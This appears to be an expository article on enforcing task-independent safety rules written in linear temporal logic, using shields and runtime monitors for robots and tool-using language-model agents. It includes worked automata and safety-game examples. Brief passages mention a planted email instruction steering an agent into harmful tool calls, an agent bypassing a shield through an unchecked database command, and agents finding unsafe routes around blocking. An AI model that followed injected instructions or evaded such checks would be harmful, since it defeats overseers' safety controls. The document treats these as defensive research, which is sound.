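# Task-independent safety rules in temporal logic for instruction-following agents

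## Instruction-following agents and safety rules in temporal logic

An instruction-following agent is a robot or program that receives its task while in use and chooses its own actions to carry it out. Examples include a household robot that fetches whatever its owner names and a language model that serves customers by calling software tools. The designers of such an agent never see most of the tasks it will receive, so they cannot test it on them. One proposal is to write the safety rules once, as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), and to enforce them whatever the task. LTL is a formal language for describing how facts change over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying programs.

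Testing an agent on a sample of tasks is enough only if safe behaviour carries over to the rest. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, found that it carries over much worse than the ability to do the task. They trained agents to copy the actions of either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. In one experiment, a neural network steered a simulated quadcopter to a target position, and the safe teacher kept out of certain cubes of space. On targets from training, the network copied both teachers closely. Its imitation error, the distance between its outputs and the teacher's, was 0.61 with the safe teacher and 0.33 with the other. On new targets, the error was 144.69 with the safe teacher and 24.81 with the other. A small language model working on customer records showed a milder version of this pattern,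 with errors of 16.48 and 15.77 on familiar tasks and 25.94 and 16.93 on new ones. These errors measure departures from the teacher rather than broken rules, and the experiments cover only learning by imitation.

Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap to how safe behaviour depends on the task. For a class of linear control problems, they proved that the best controller can change far more sharply from one task to the next when it must also withstand worst-case disturbances, though for some systems their bound is too weak to guarantee any difference. In the quadcopter experiment, however, the forbidden cubes were the same for every target, and only the detour around them changed.

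Results on one kind of task can also fail to predict results on another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, gives average safety pass rates of about 46% and 23% for two language models working as agents. The best rates on any subset of those tests were 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. The two exercises used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

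In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed separating fixed safety rules from the changing requirements of a task. A self-driving car, for example, must keep to the correct lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit on every trip, so engineers can write these rules as a fixed safety specification. A learning algorithm handles the task specification, which includes the destination and the passenger's preference for speed or smoothness. A component called a shield blocks or replaces actions that would leave the agent unable to keep following the safety rules. Designers could instead write the safety rules into the task formula, an option that *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) mentions before treating safety separately.

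Stating the goal does not replace safety rules. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that ending at the sofa and reaching the sofa without crossing a certain region are different requirements. A goal about the final state expresses only the first. The robot experiments in *STeP* (2026) score task success, rule violations and "safe success" separately, because a run can finish the task and break a constraint on the way. When an agent uses software tools, the harm may not be visible in any one step, so rules against it have to cover whole runs. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent into a damaging series of tool calls that are individually ordinary.

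### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state *s*, which for a delivery robot might consist of its position and battery charge. The agent picks an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

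Each step also yields a numerical reward *r*. The agent's return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

In the formal set-up of Slutzky and colleagues, only the reward in the environment depends on the task, and the policy receives the task as an extra input. A new instruction leaves the states, available actions and transition probabilities unchanged, so a rule about states and actions keeps its meaning.

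### Propositions and traces

A robot's state is a long list of numbers, such as joint angles, but safety rules use propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false at each step. Examples are *docked* ("the robot is on its charging dock") and *flat* ("the battery is flat"). A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true there. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, its trace is the sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formulas refer only to this trace. Propositions can also record actions. For a customer-service assistant, *read* can be true at exactly the steps where the assistant opens an account.

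Theoretical work often takes the labelling function as given. For example, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to carry out unseen LTL tasks, assumes a known one. In practice, the labelling function can be the weakest part of the system. A program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and a rule about sending covers only those that its definition of "send" includes. Some propositions have no exact test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of whether an email "contains PII" (personal information), which only a fallible judge can decide.

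### How LTL formulas work

LTL formulas combine propositions using the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with operators for time. Two of the time operators, X and U, are enough to define the others.

| Formula | Name | Condition for it to hold at step *i* |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at step *i* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step |
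| G φ | always | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *k* |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at step *i* and at every later step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Operators nest, so G(*delete* → X *notify*) requires a notification at the step after every deletion.

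In LTL, the rule "the battery is never flat away from the dock" becomes G(*flat* → *docked*), which means that at every step, if the battery is flat, the robot is on the dock. Evaluating the rule involves checking the part in brackets one step at a time.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, true propositions | docked | none | docked, flat | docked |
| *flat* → *docked* | true | true | true | true |
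| Run B, true propositions | docked | none | flat | docked, flat |
| *flat* → *docked* | true | true | **false** | true |

Run A satisfies the rule through step 3, even though the battery runs flat. Run B violates it at step 2. Someone carries the robot back to its dock at step 3, but no later event can undo the violation, because "always" also covers step 2.

The second rule, "no account is read before the user is authenticated", constrains the order of events. Its formula is ¬*read* W *auth*. If nothing happens at step 0, the user authenticates at step 1 and the assistant reads the account at step 2, the formula holds. *Read* is false at step 0, as required, and the formula places no restriction on reading from step 1 onward because *auth* is then true. If the assistant instead reads the account at step 1 and the user authenticates at step 2, the formula fails because *read* is true before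 *auth* has held. If the user only asks about opening hours and neither event ever occurs, the weak until still holds. The ordinary until, ¬*read* U *auth*, would fail because it also requires authentication to happen at some point, so an assistant bound by it would have to make every visitor log in.

The formula ¬*read* W *auth* permits a reading at the same step as authentication. It also stops constraining the assistant after the first login, even if the user then logs out. If the designers want protection after a logout, they need G(*read* → *loggedin*), where *loggedin* becomes false when the session ends. The English sentence could mean either formula, so translating ordinary language into logic can introduce errors.

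Formally, LTL traces are infinite. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a program that stops as one that repeats its last state forever. In a version of LTL for finite traces, often written LTLf, "eventually" means "by the last step", and any "next" formula is false at the last step because no step follows.

### Safety and liveness

When a run breaks either example rule, an observer can point to the step at which it did so. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix of a property as a finite sequence that cannot be extended to an infinite trace satisfying the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The bad prefixes of G *p* are the finite sequences in which *p* is false at some step, and those of ¬*read* W *auth* are the finite sequences in which a *read* comes before any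 *auth*.

The battery rule is an invariant, the simplest kind of rule, so a monitor can check it by looking at each step alone. The account rule is not an invariant, because whether a reading is acceptable depends on what came earlier. To check it, a monitor has to keep track of only whether the user has authenticated yet.

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property, by contrast, as one that every finite sequence can be extended to satisfy. For example, a robot that has gone a million steps without docking has not violated F *docked*, because it may still dock at the next step. "Every reported gas leak is eventually passed on to a person" is about safety in the ordinary sense, but in LTL it is a liveness property.

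Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬*read* U *auth*, which uses the ordinary until, is equivalent to (¬*read* W *auth*) ∧ F *auth*, where the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

A property P can be treated as the set of traces that satisfy it. Let C be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. C is a safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of all traces except those in C but not in P. Any trace in both C and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both, so P is the intersection of C and L.

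We still need to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite sequence has a continuation in L. Take any finite sequence. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the sequence is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside C and are therefore in L, which contains everything outside C.

### What a blocking component can enforce

A monitor that can only refuse an agent's actions must base each decision on the run so far. If a property is not a safety property, then by definition some violating trace has no bad prefix, which means that each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of an acceptable run. A monitor that never intervenes on this trace allows the violation, while one that intervenes at any point also blocks an acceptable run that began the same way. Schneider showed in 2000 that monitors that work by halting a program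 can enforce only safety properties.

Ray extends the result to tool-using agents, with a gate that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. Assuming the gate gets reliable answers about the propositions and never interferes with a compliant run, it can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still good. Ray's example of a rule the gate cannot enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The gate cannot reverse a payment once it has been made, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with the run in which the confirmation would have followed. A stronger mechanism could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but that works only for actions that can wait.

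Designers can often replace "eventually" with a deadline. "A confirmation follows within ten steps" is a safety property, since ten steps without one form a bad prefix. But blocking cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps, halting the program does enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this difference into the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

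That distinction separates the two example rules. Reading an account is an action, so a monitor that records whether the user has authenticated can block it just before it happens. Battery drain is not an action and cannot be blocked. A robot far from its dock with one per cent of charge left has not yet broken the battery rule, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The component has to step in earlier, at the last point from which the robot can still get back to the dock. To find that point, it needs a model of how fast the battery drains and how far away the dock is. Runtime monitors for language-model agents mostly do not look that far ahead; the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that they provide only one-step or short-horizon guarantees.

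## Building a shield from a rule and a model

Engineers can compute in advance when a shield must intervene, using the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. This computation, called shield synthesis, lists the allowed actions for every situation in the model. It grew out of work on hardware, where designers wanted to keep a circuit within its rules while it ran.

### Origins in runtime enforcement

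Runtime enforcement is the study of mechanisms that monitor a running program and keep it from breaking a rule. Schneider's monitors do this by halting the program. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, describe two more flexible mechanisms. Edit automata, from Ligatti and colleagues, can suppress or insert actions, and a method from Falcone and colleagues holds actions in a buffer until they are known to be safe. None of these suits a circuit that must produce an output at every clock tick, because such a circuit cannot stop, skip a tick or wait. Bloem and colleagues therefore designed a component, which they called a shield, that reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and replaces a wrong output within the same tick.

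Bloem and colleagues' main example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A controller that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all these rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield may change an output only when it has to, and as little as possible. They attached their shield to a controller with two deliberate bugs. In the test run, the shield overrode one direct switch of green from the farm road to the highway and one green light shown while an emergency vehicle approached, and it left every other output unchanged.

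After correcting an output, the shield must judge later outputs without knowing which legal output the faulty circuit should have given. The 2015 design tracks all the legal possibilities until later outputs show which one applies. It may change outputs for at most *k* ticks in a row after a violation. If another violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes. For some rules no finite *k* exists, and *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) handles these with a shield that recovers as soon as the circuit's own behaviour allows. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) measures interference by Hamming distance, the number of output bits that differ, and uses it to keep the cumulative deviation small.

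Bloem and colleagues built their shields from the rules alone, so the shields had to allow for any input following any other. For a battery-powered robot, that would include the battery emptying in a single step, so no trip away from the dock would be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues added a model of the environment in 2017, when they adapted shields to learning agents. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* that the shield's job also changed, from overwriting a system's faulty outputs to blocking actions that would lead to an unsafe result.

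### From the formula to an automaton

The construction begins by turning the safety formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. Its current state records everything about the past that can still affect whether the rule is broken. When the trace becomes a bad prefix, the automaton enters an error state and never leaves it.

One way to build the automaton is to rewrite the formula after every step into the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For weak until, the rewriting uses the equivalence

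φ W ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

For example, the account rule, ¬*read* W *auth*, becomes "true" if *auth* is true at the current step, because nothing remains to check. It becomes "false" if *read* is true and *auth* is false. If both are false, the same formula applies from the next step on. Each distinct result is a state of the automaton.

| Current state | Neither *read* nor *auth* | *read* without *auth* | *auth*, with or without *read* |
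|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (¬*read* W *auth*) | waiting | error | free |
| Free ("true") | free | free | free |
| Error ("false") | error | error | error |

*LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017) uses rewriting of this kind and reports that most translations of safety formulas end in a single error state with no exit. For the battery rule, G(*flat* → *docked*), the rewriting returns the same formula after every step that obeys the rule, so the automaton has one working state and the error state.

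### Adding a model of the environment

The automaton represents the rule, and an abstract model of the environment represents facts such as how batteries drain and how far a robot moves in one step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to derive this model from an MDP. Engineers keep only the state features relevant to the rule, and for a worst-case guarantee they replace each probability distribution with a free choice by an adversary. The model then lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities.

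Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that every run that can occur in reality must also be possible in the model, though the model may contain runs that never occur. The model can be finite and coarse even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from 0 by their distance from the dock, which is cell 0. Its battery holds a charge from 0 to 6. At each step the robot can move one cell away from the dock, move one cell toward it or stay. Every step uses one unit of charge except a step spent on the dock, which refills the battery to 6. A real robot also has joint angles, camera images and perhaps a parcel, but the model leaves these out because they don't affect the battery rule. Five cells and seven charge levels give 35 states.

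Engineers then combine the automaton and the model into a product, in which each state pairs an automaton state with a model state. Both parts advance together whenever the robot acts. The battery rule has only one working state, so the product still has 35 states, counting those in which the rule is broken. A rule that requires tracking one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a user has logged in, would double the number of states.

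The real environment may still depart from the model. A correct shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues counts any such departure as an automatic win for the agent, and the shield blocks nothing from then on.

### The safety game and its winning region

The product defines a safety game between the agent and its environment. At each turn, the agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes the model permits. The agent wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win no matter what the environment picks.

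Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, give the standard way to compute this region. Let T(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. For a game in which the agent moves first, the computation is

W₀ = the set of all safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ Pre(Wᵢ)

Pre(W) = {*s* : there is an action *a* such that every state in T(*s*, *a*) lies in W}.

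Each round removes the states in which no action guarantees that the play stays inside the current set. If the environment moves first, a state remains only if, for every environment move, the agent has a reply that keeps the play inside the set. With finitely many states, some round eventually removes nothing, and the computation stops. The final set W is a fixed point, meaning another round would leave it unchanged.

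Every state in W has an action that is certain to lead back into W, so the agent can stay safe forever. From a state that drops out in round *i*, the environment can force the play into an unsafe state within *i* steps.

For the corridor robot, the unsafe states are the four in which the charge is 0 and the robot is in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4. An empty battery on the dock is acceptable. Removing these four states leaves 31 in W₀. The rounds then go as follows.

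- In round 1, consider charge 1. Any step away from the dock brings the charge to 0, so the robot must be on the dock after that step. This is possible from cell 1 but not from cells 2, 3 and 4, and those three states drop out.
- In round 2, consider charge 2. After one step the charge is 1, which is now enough only on the dock or in cell 1. The robot can get there from cell 2 but not from cells 3 and 4, so two states drop out.
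- In round 3, consider charge 3. From cell 4 the robot can get no closer than cell 3 with charge 2, a state that dropped out in round 2. This one state drops out.
- In round 4 nothing changes. From cell 4 with charge 4, the robot can move to cell 3 with charge 3 and continue home.

The table shows the result. "W" marks a winning state, "unsafe" marks a state that breaks the rule, and a number gives the round in which a state drops out.

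| Charge | Cell 0 (dock) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 5 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 4 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 3 | W | W | W | W | 3 |
| 2 | W | W | W | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | W | W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | W | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Four states are unsafe, six more are already lost, and 25 are winning. The winning states are exactly those in which the charge is at least the distance home. This condition follows from the rule and the model together, although the rule itself refers only to a flat battery and the dock.

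### Reading off the allowed actions

The shield allows an action in a winning state if every possible outcome stays in the winning region:

allowed(*s*) = {*a* : every state in T(*s*, *a*) lies in W}.

For the robot away from its dock, the answer depends only on its spare charge, which is the charge minus the distance home.

| Spare charge | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | move home |
| 1 | move home, stay |
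| 2 or more | move home, stay, move out (if there is a cell further out) |

On the dock, staying is always allowed, and leaving requires a charge of at least 2.

Suppose a user sends the robot to cell 4 with a full battery. It arrives in cell 1 with charge 5, in cell 2 with charge 4 and in cell 3 with charge 3. Its spare charge is then 0, so the shield permits only the move home, and the robot reaches the dock with an empty battery. It can never reach cell 4 on its own, since four steps out and four steps back would need a capacity of 8. Cell 4 with charge 4, 5 or 6 is a winning state, but the robot could be in that state only if someone carried it there.

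So far each action has had a single outcome. Now suppose a passer-by can obstruct one move per trip after the robot has left the dock, so that the robot stays where it is and loses a unit of charge. The model must also record whether the obstruction has already happened on this trip. Until it happens, the robot needs a charge of at least its distance home plus one. It would arrive in cell 3 with charge 3 and need 4, so the shield turns it back at cell 2. Visiting cell 3 would require a capacity of 7.

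A correct shield can be useless if its model is too pessimistic. If the model let the passer-by obstruct every move, the robot might never get home from any cell. Only the seven dock states would then be winning, and the shield would keep the robot on its dock forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a rule that needs more memory. A 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each change its inlet valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. They write the limit on closing as

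G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → (XX *close* ∧ XXX *close*)),

with a matching formula for opening. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The product of automaton and model has 602 states. In the resulting shield, the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, enough to survive three seconds of outflow with the valve shut. As with the robot, both thresholds come out of the computation.

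### Why the shield interferes as little as possible

A shield that never let the robot leave its dock would also satisfy the battery rule. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) notes that, for software agents, a shield that permits only halting always meets the safety requirement but is "safe and useless". Requiring minimal interference excludes such shields.

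The shield from the safety game meets this demand in the sense that any other shield that is correct for all environments fitting the model must block every action it blocks. It blocks an action only when the model permits an outcome outside the winning region, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does next. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the result by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action carries a nonzero probability of a later violation.

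There is therefore one largest set of allowed behaviours. In game terms, the shield is the maximally permissive winning strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the classical result that this strategy is unique and depends only on the current state of the game. The shield therefore needs no record of the past beyond what the product state contains.

According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a classical shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the safety specification. However, the agent must satisfy it under every outcome in the model. A robot that visits cell 3 on a day without passers-by breaks no rule, but a shield whose model allows one obstruction per trip still stops it at cell 2. A more accurate model would reduce such blocking. Shields that tolerate a small probability of violation would also reduce it, but they need a different theory.

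Minimal interference also doesn't take the task into account. With spare charge 1, the robot may go home or wait, and the shield has no basis for choosing between them.

### How a shield differs from a monitor

Unlike the shield, a simple monitor blocks an action only if that action would break the rule at the next step. On the trip to cell 4 without obstructions, a robot under the monitor goes to cell 4 and then turns back.

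| Step | With the monitor | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock, charge 6 | dock, charge 6 |
| 1 | cell 1, charge 5 | cell 1, charge 5 |
| 2 | cell 2, charge 4 | cell 2, charge 4 |
| 3 | cell 3, charge 3 | cell 3, charge 3 |
| 4 | cell 4, charge 2 | cell 2, charge 2 |
| 5 | cell 3, charge 1 | cell 1, charge 1 |
| 6 | cell 2, charge 0: **violation** | dock, charge 0 |

The monitor does not intervene before step 5, when the robot is in cell 3 with charge 1. By then, all three actions lead to an empty battery away from the dock. The shield intervenes earlier, blocking the move to cell 4 at step 3.

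The formula allows the robot in cell 3 with charge 1 to be on its dock at the next step and stay there. Only the model rules this out. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds shields for teams of agents, uses both the formula and the model. The automaton recognises histories that violate the formula however they continue, and a fixed point over the product of the automaton and the environment then accounts for what the environment can do.

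A machine with momentum can also reach a point where it hasn't yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In circuits, an input can cause the violation. Bloem and colleagues describe a rule under which, after one particular output, the next input determines whether an error follows. Their shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to correct the earlier output.

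For the account rule, the monitor and the shield behave identically because the assistant can always refrain from reading, so the fixed-point computation stops at W₀ without removing any states. Looking ahead matters only if some safe state leaves the agent without a safe action, as happens when a battery drains, a vehicle keeps rolling or another party can act.

### What the computation costs

Solving the game takes relatively little computation. When a state drops out, an efficient algorithm goes directly to the states that can lead there and deletes the actions responsible, instead of sweeping through every state each round. A state that loses its last action also drops out. Each action can be deleted from each state only once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the game. *Towards Responsible AI* gives the complexity as O(|S|·|A|) for a game with |S| states and |A| actions.

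The obstacle is the size of the game. Each yes-or-no fact in the model can double the number of states. If the rule depended on whether each of ten doors in the corridor was open or closed, the robot's 35 states would become 35,840. With thirty doors, there would be more than 37 billion.

The automaton can grow even faster, doubly exponentially in the length *n* of the safety formula. Kupferman and Vardi proved that an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes needs at most 2^(2^O(*n*)) states and, in the worst case, at least 2^(2^Ω(√*n*)). The upper bound comes from two successive translations. The first is the usual translation of an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and whose size can be exponential in *n*. The second produces an automaton that tracks the set of all states the nondeterministic one could be in. If the nondeterministic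 automaton has *N* states, there are 2^*N* such sets.

Their lower bound uses a rule about codes. A trace contains a series of *m*-bit codes and then a marker, and the code right after the marker must not have appeared before it. A formula whose length grows with the square of *m* can express this rule. The automaton, however, must record which of the 2^*m* possible codes have already appeared, and there are 2^(2^*m*) combinations. That is 256 combinations for 3-bit codes and more than four billion for 5-bit codes.

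Rules in common use tend to be much simpler. Bloem and colleagues tried the first ten patterns from a catalogue of common LTL specifications. Those without a deadline had automata of two to four states, and synthesis took about a third of a second or less. Patterns with deadlines took longer because the automaton has to count steps. For one pattern, which requires one event to come before another within a set number of steps, synthesis time rose from 5.4 seconds with a limit of 12 steps to 377 seconds with a limit of 16. Part of this growth is specific to the 2015 design, which tracks sets of automaton states after each correction. A shield that blocks actions doesn't need to track these sets, because the action the agent took is always known.

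Engineers can also avoid listing states one by one. Zhu and colleagues represent sets of states as compact logical expressions and apply the fixed-point formula to those. In their experiments, listing the states worked well for small formulas, but this symbolic method did best overall.

Rules about motion also enlarge the game, because a single position does not reveal speed or acceleration. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that remember several past positions of a simulated car. On a grid of 41 by 41 positions, with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory on a laptop. Storing one position fewer produced the same shield in 1.9 seconds with 220 megabytes. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions with one more limit, only a third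 method finished within the 60 seconds allowed. It solves the limits in order and discards combinations of positions from which the game is already lost. When the car could go faster and the limits were looser, none of the three methods finished in time.

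## Why the guarantee carries over to new tasks, and what it assumes

Engineers compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment, without a description of the task. The same shield can therefore keep the agent within its rules on every task, including new ones. A short induction proves this, but the proof relies on assumptions that can fail in practice.

### The proposition and its proof

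As before, W is the winning region, T(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that can follow action *a* in state *s*, and allowed(*s*) is the set of actions certain to lead back into W. The following proposition is the central claim.

> If a run starts in W and the agent takes only allowed actions, the run never breaks the rule, whatever the task or the policy that chooses the actions.

The proof shows by induction that every state of the run lies in W. The first state lies in W by assumption. Suppose the state *sₜ* lies in W. W contains only states with at least one allowed action, so the agent always has an allowed action to take. Whichever allowed action *a* it executes, every state in T(*sₜ*, *a*) lies in W. The real next state is one of these, so *sₜ₊₁* also lies in W.

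All states in W are safe, so the automaton that tracks the rule never enters its error state, which means that no finite beginning of the run is a bad prefix. Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so this run satisfies the rule.

This argument doesn't use the reward or the instruction. An instruction can change which allowed action the agent picks, but the induction holds for every allowed action. The guarantee therefore holds even if the policy is badly trained, acts at random or follows an attacker's instructions. The argument also doesn't rely on statistics about past tasks, so the guarantee is no weaker on tasks that differ from the training tasks.

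Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) state in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that, in an MDP, every run that any policy can produce under a shield is safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines a shield as sound if every policy that complies with it satisfies the specification.

The argument also works for continuous motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that must stop before a point *e* on its track. At each control cycle, the train may brake at rate *B*, or it may accelerate if it will still have room to stop afterwards. If *x* is its position and *v* its speed, the proof uses the condition

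*x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*,

which means that the train can still stop in time. The condition holds at the start, every permitted choice preserves it, and it implies *x* ≤ *e*. A learning algorithm can then optimise the driving for speed, energy use or passenger comfort, and the same proof covers all three.

### How the premises can fail

The induction holds only if the model permits the real next state. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case where this fails, using Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. They built the shield from a model in which oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. This was correct during training, and the shielded agent had a success rate of 1.00. During evaluation, oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached a certain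 level, and the success rate dropped to 0.00. The rule against running out of oxygen had not changed, but the shield's winning region included states from which the submarine could no longer surface in time.

In some environments, a permanent guarantee is impossible. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, point out that if random disturbances have no upper limit, the probability of staying inside a bounded region forever is zero. An imperfect model can still be useful. The driving experiments in *Towards Responsible AI* used a conservative model that matched the simulator most of the time, and this was enough to enforce the rule in those runs. Because the proposition requires the model to be right all the time, it doesn't cover this result, which is only experimental evidence about one simulator.

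The labelling function has to be right too, because the shield looks up its allowed actions for the state that the sensors report. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Given the aircraft's true position and heading, the underlying shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the aircraft within its limits. Scarbro and Mangal simulated perception errors at rates based on data from a real network, and strengthened the shield to allow for these errors. With the version they judged strongest on this benchmark, the aircraft still left its limits in 25.5% of runs, each at most 20 steps long. In another 21.5%, the shield blocked every action and the aircraft was stuck.

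Every action must also pass through the shield, so engineers cannot safely switch it off after training. In one design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward that follows. The agent can then learn to propose unsafe actions because it never experiences their consequences, so the shield has to stay on. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that engineers may discard a shield used only for training once the agent has learned an optimal policy. The proposition does not support this, because it covers only runs in which the shield limits every choice. An agent might also get around a working shield, for example by reading customer accounts through a database command that the shield does not check.

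If a run starts outside W, the shield may be unable to keep it safe. A train travelling at 40 metres per second with a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared needs 800 metres to stop. If an operator switches on its shield 700 metres before the stopping point, the train will overshoot even if it brakes immediately. Brorholt and colleagues call it "hopeless" to ensure safety from such states and consider only runs that start in winning states. A new task can start outside W if, for example, the user carries a robot with a low battery to a distant room before giving it an instruction.

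The last step of the proof works only for safety properties, so the proof does not cover a liveness property such as eventually reporting every gas leak. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues handle some liveness properties, but only by blocking actions that would make the goal impossible to reach. They never force the agent to pursue the goal, so the agent can postpone it forever.

Finally, the proof applies to the formula as written, which may differ from what its author meant. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people understand LTL, lists common misconceptions. If the formula is wrong, the shield enforces the wrong rule on every task.

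### Tasks that the rule makes impossible

The proposition guarantees that the agent keeps the rule, but not that it finishes the task. A task and a rule can be incompatible even if each is achievable on its own. For instance, the battery-powered robot can reach the far end of its corridor or keep its battery rule, but it cannot do both.

Seaquest is another example. When a diver appears at some depth, the submarine should eventually go there. It could meet all these goals with the original oxygen supply, but when oxygen ran down faster, some became impossible without breaking the rule against running out. Georgescu and colleagues' adaptive shield, which changes its specification when the model proves wrong, kept the oxygen rule and weakened those goals.

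An ordinary shield gives no warning of such a conflict. It keeps permitting safe actions, and the user sees only that the task remains unfinished. Engineers can check for a conflict in advance by deleting the blocked actions from the model and testing whether the goal is still reachable. They would have to repeat this check for every new task, because the result depends on the goal.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which tool-using agents had 94% of their unsafe actions blocked and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents also found other unsafe routes, so tasks that conflict with the safety rules do not explain the whole shortfall.

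### Combining several rules

Enforcing two rules separately may be possible when enforcing both is not. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, but it must be off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion:

G(*highwater* → X *pump*)

G(*methane* → X ¬*pump*).

A controller can satisfy the first rule by always pumping and the second by never pumping. But if high water and methane occur at the same step, the pump must be both on and off at the next step. A controller can enforce both rules only if high water and methane never occur together, which the original specification assumes.

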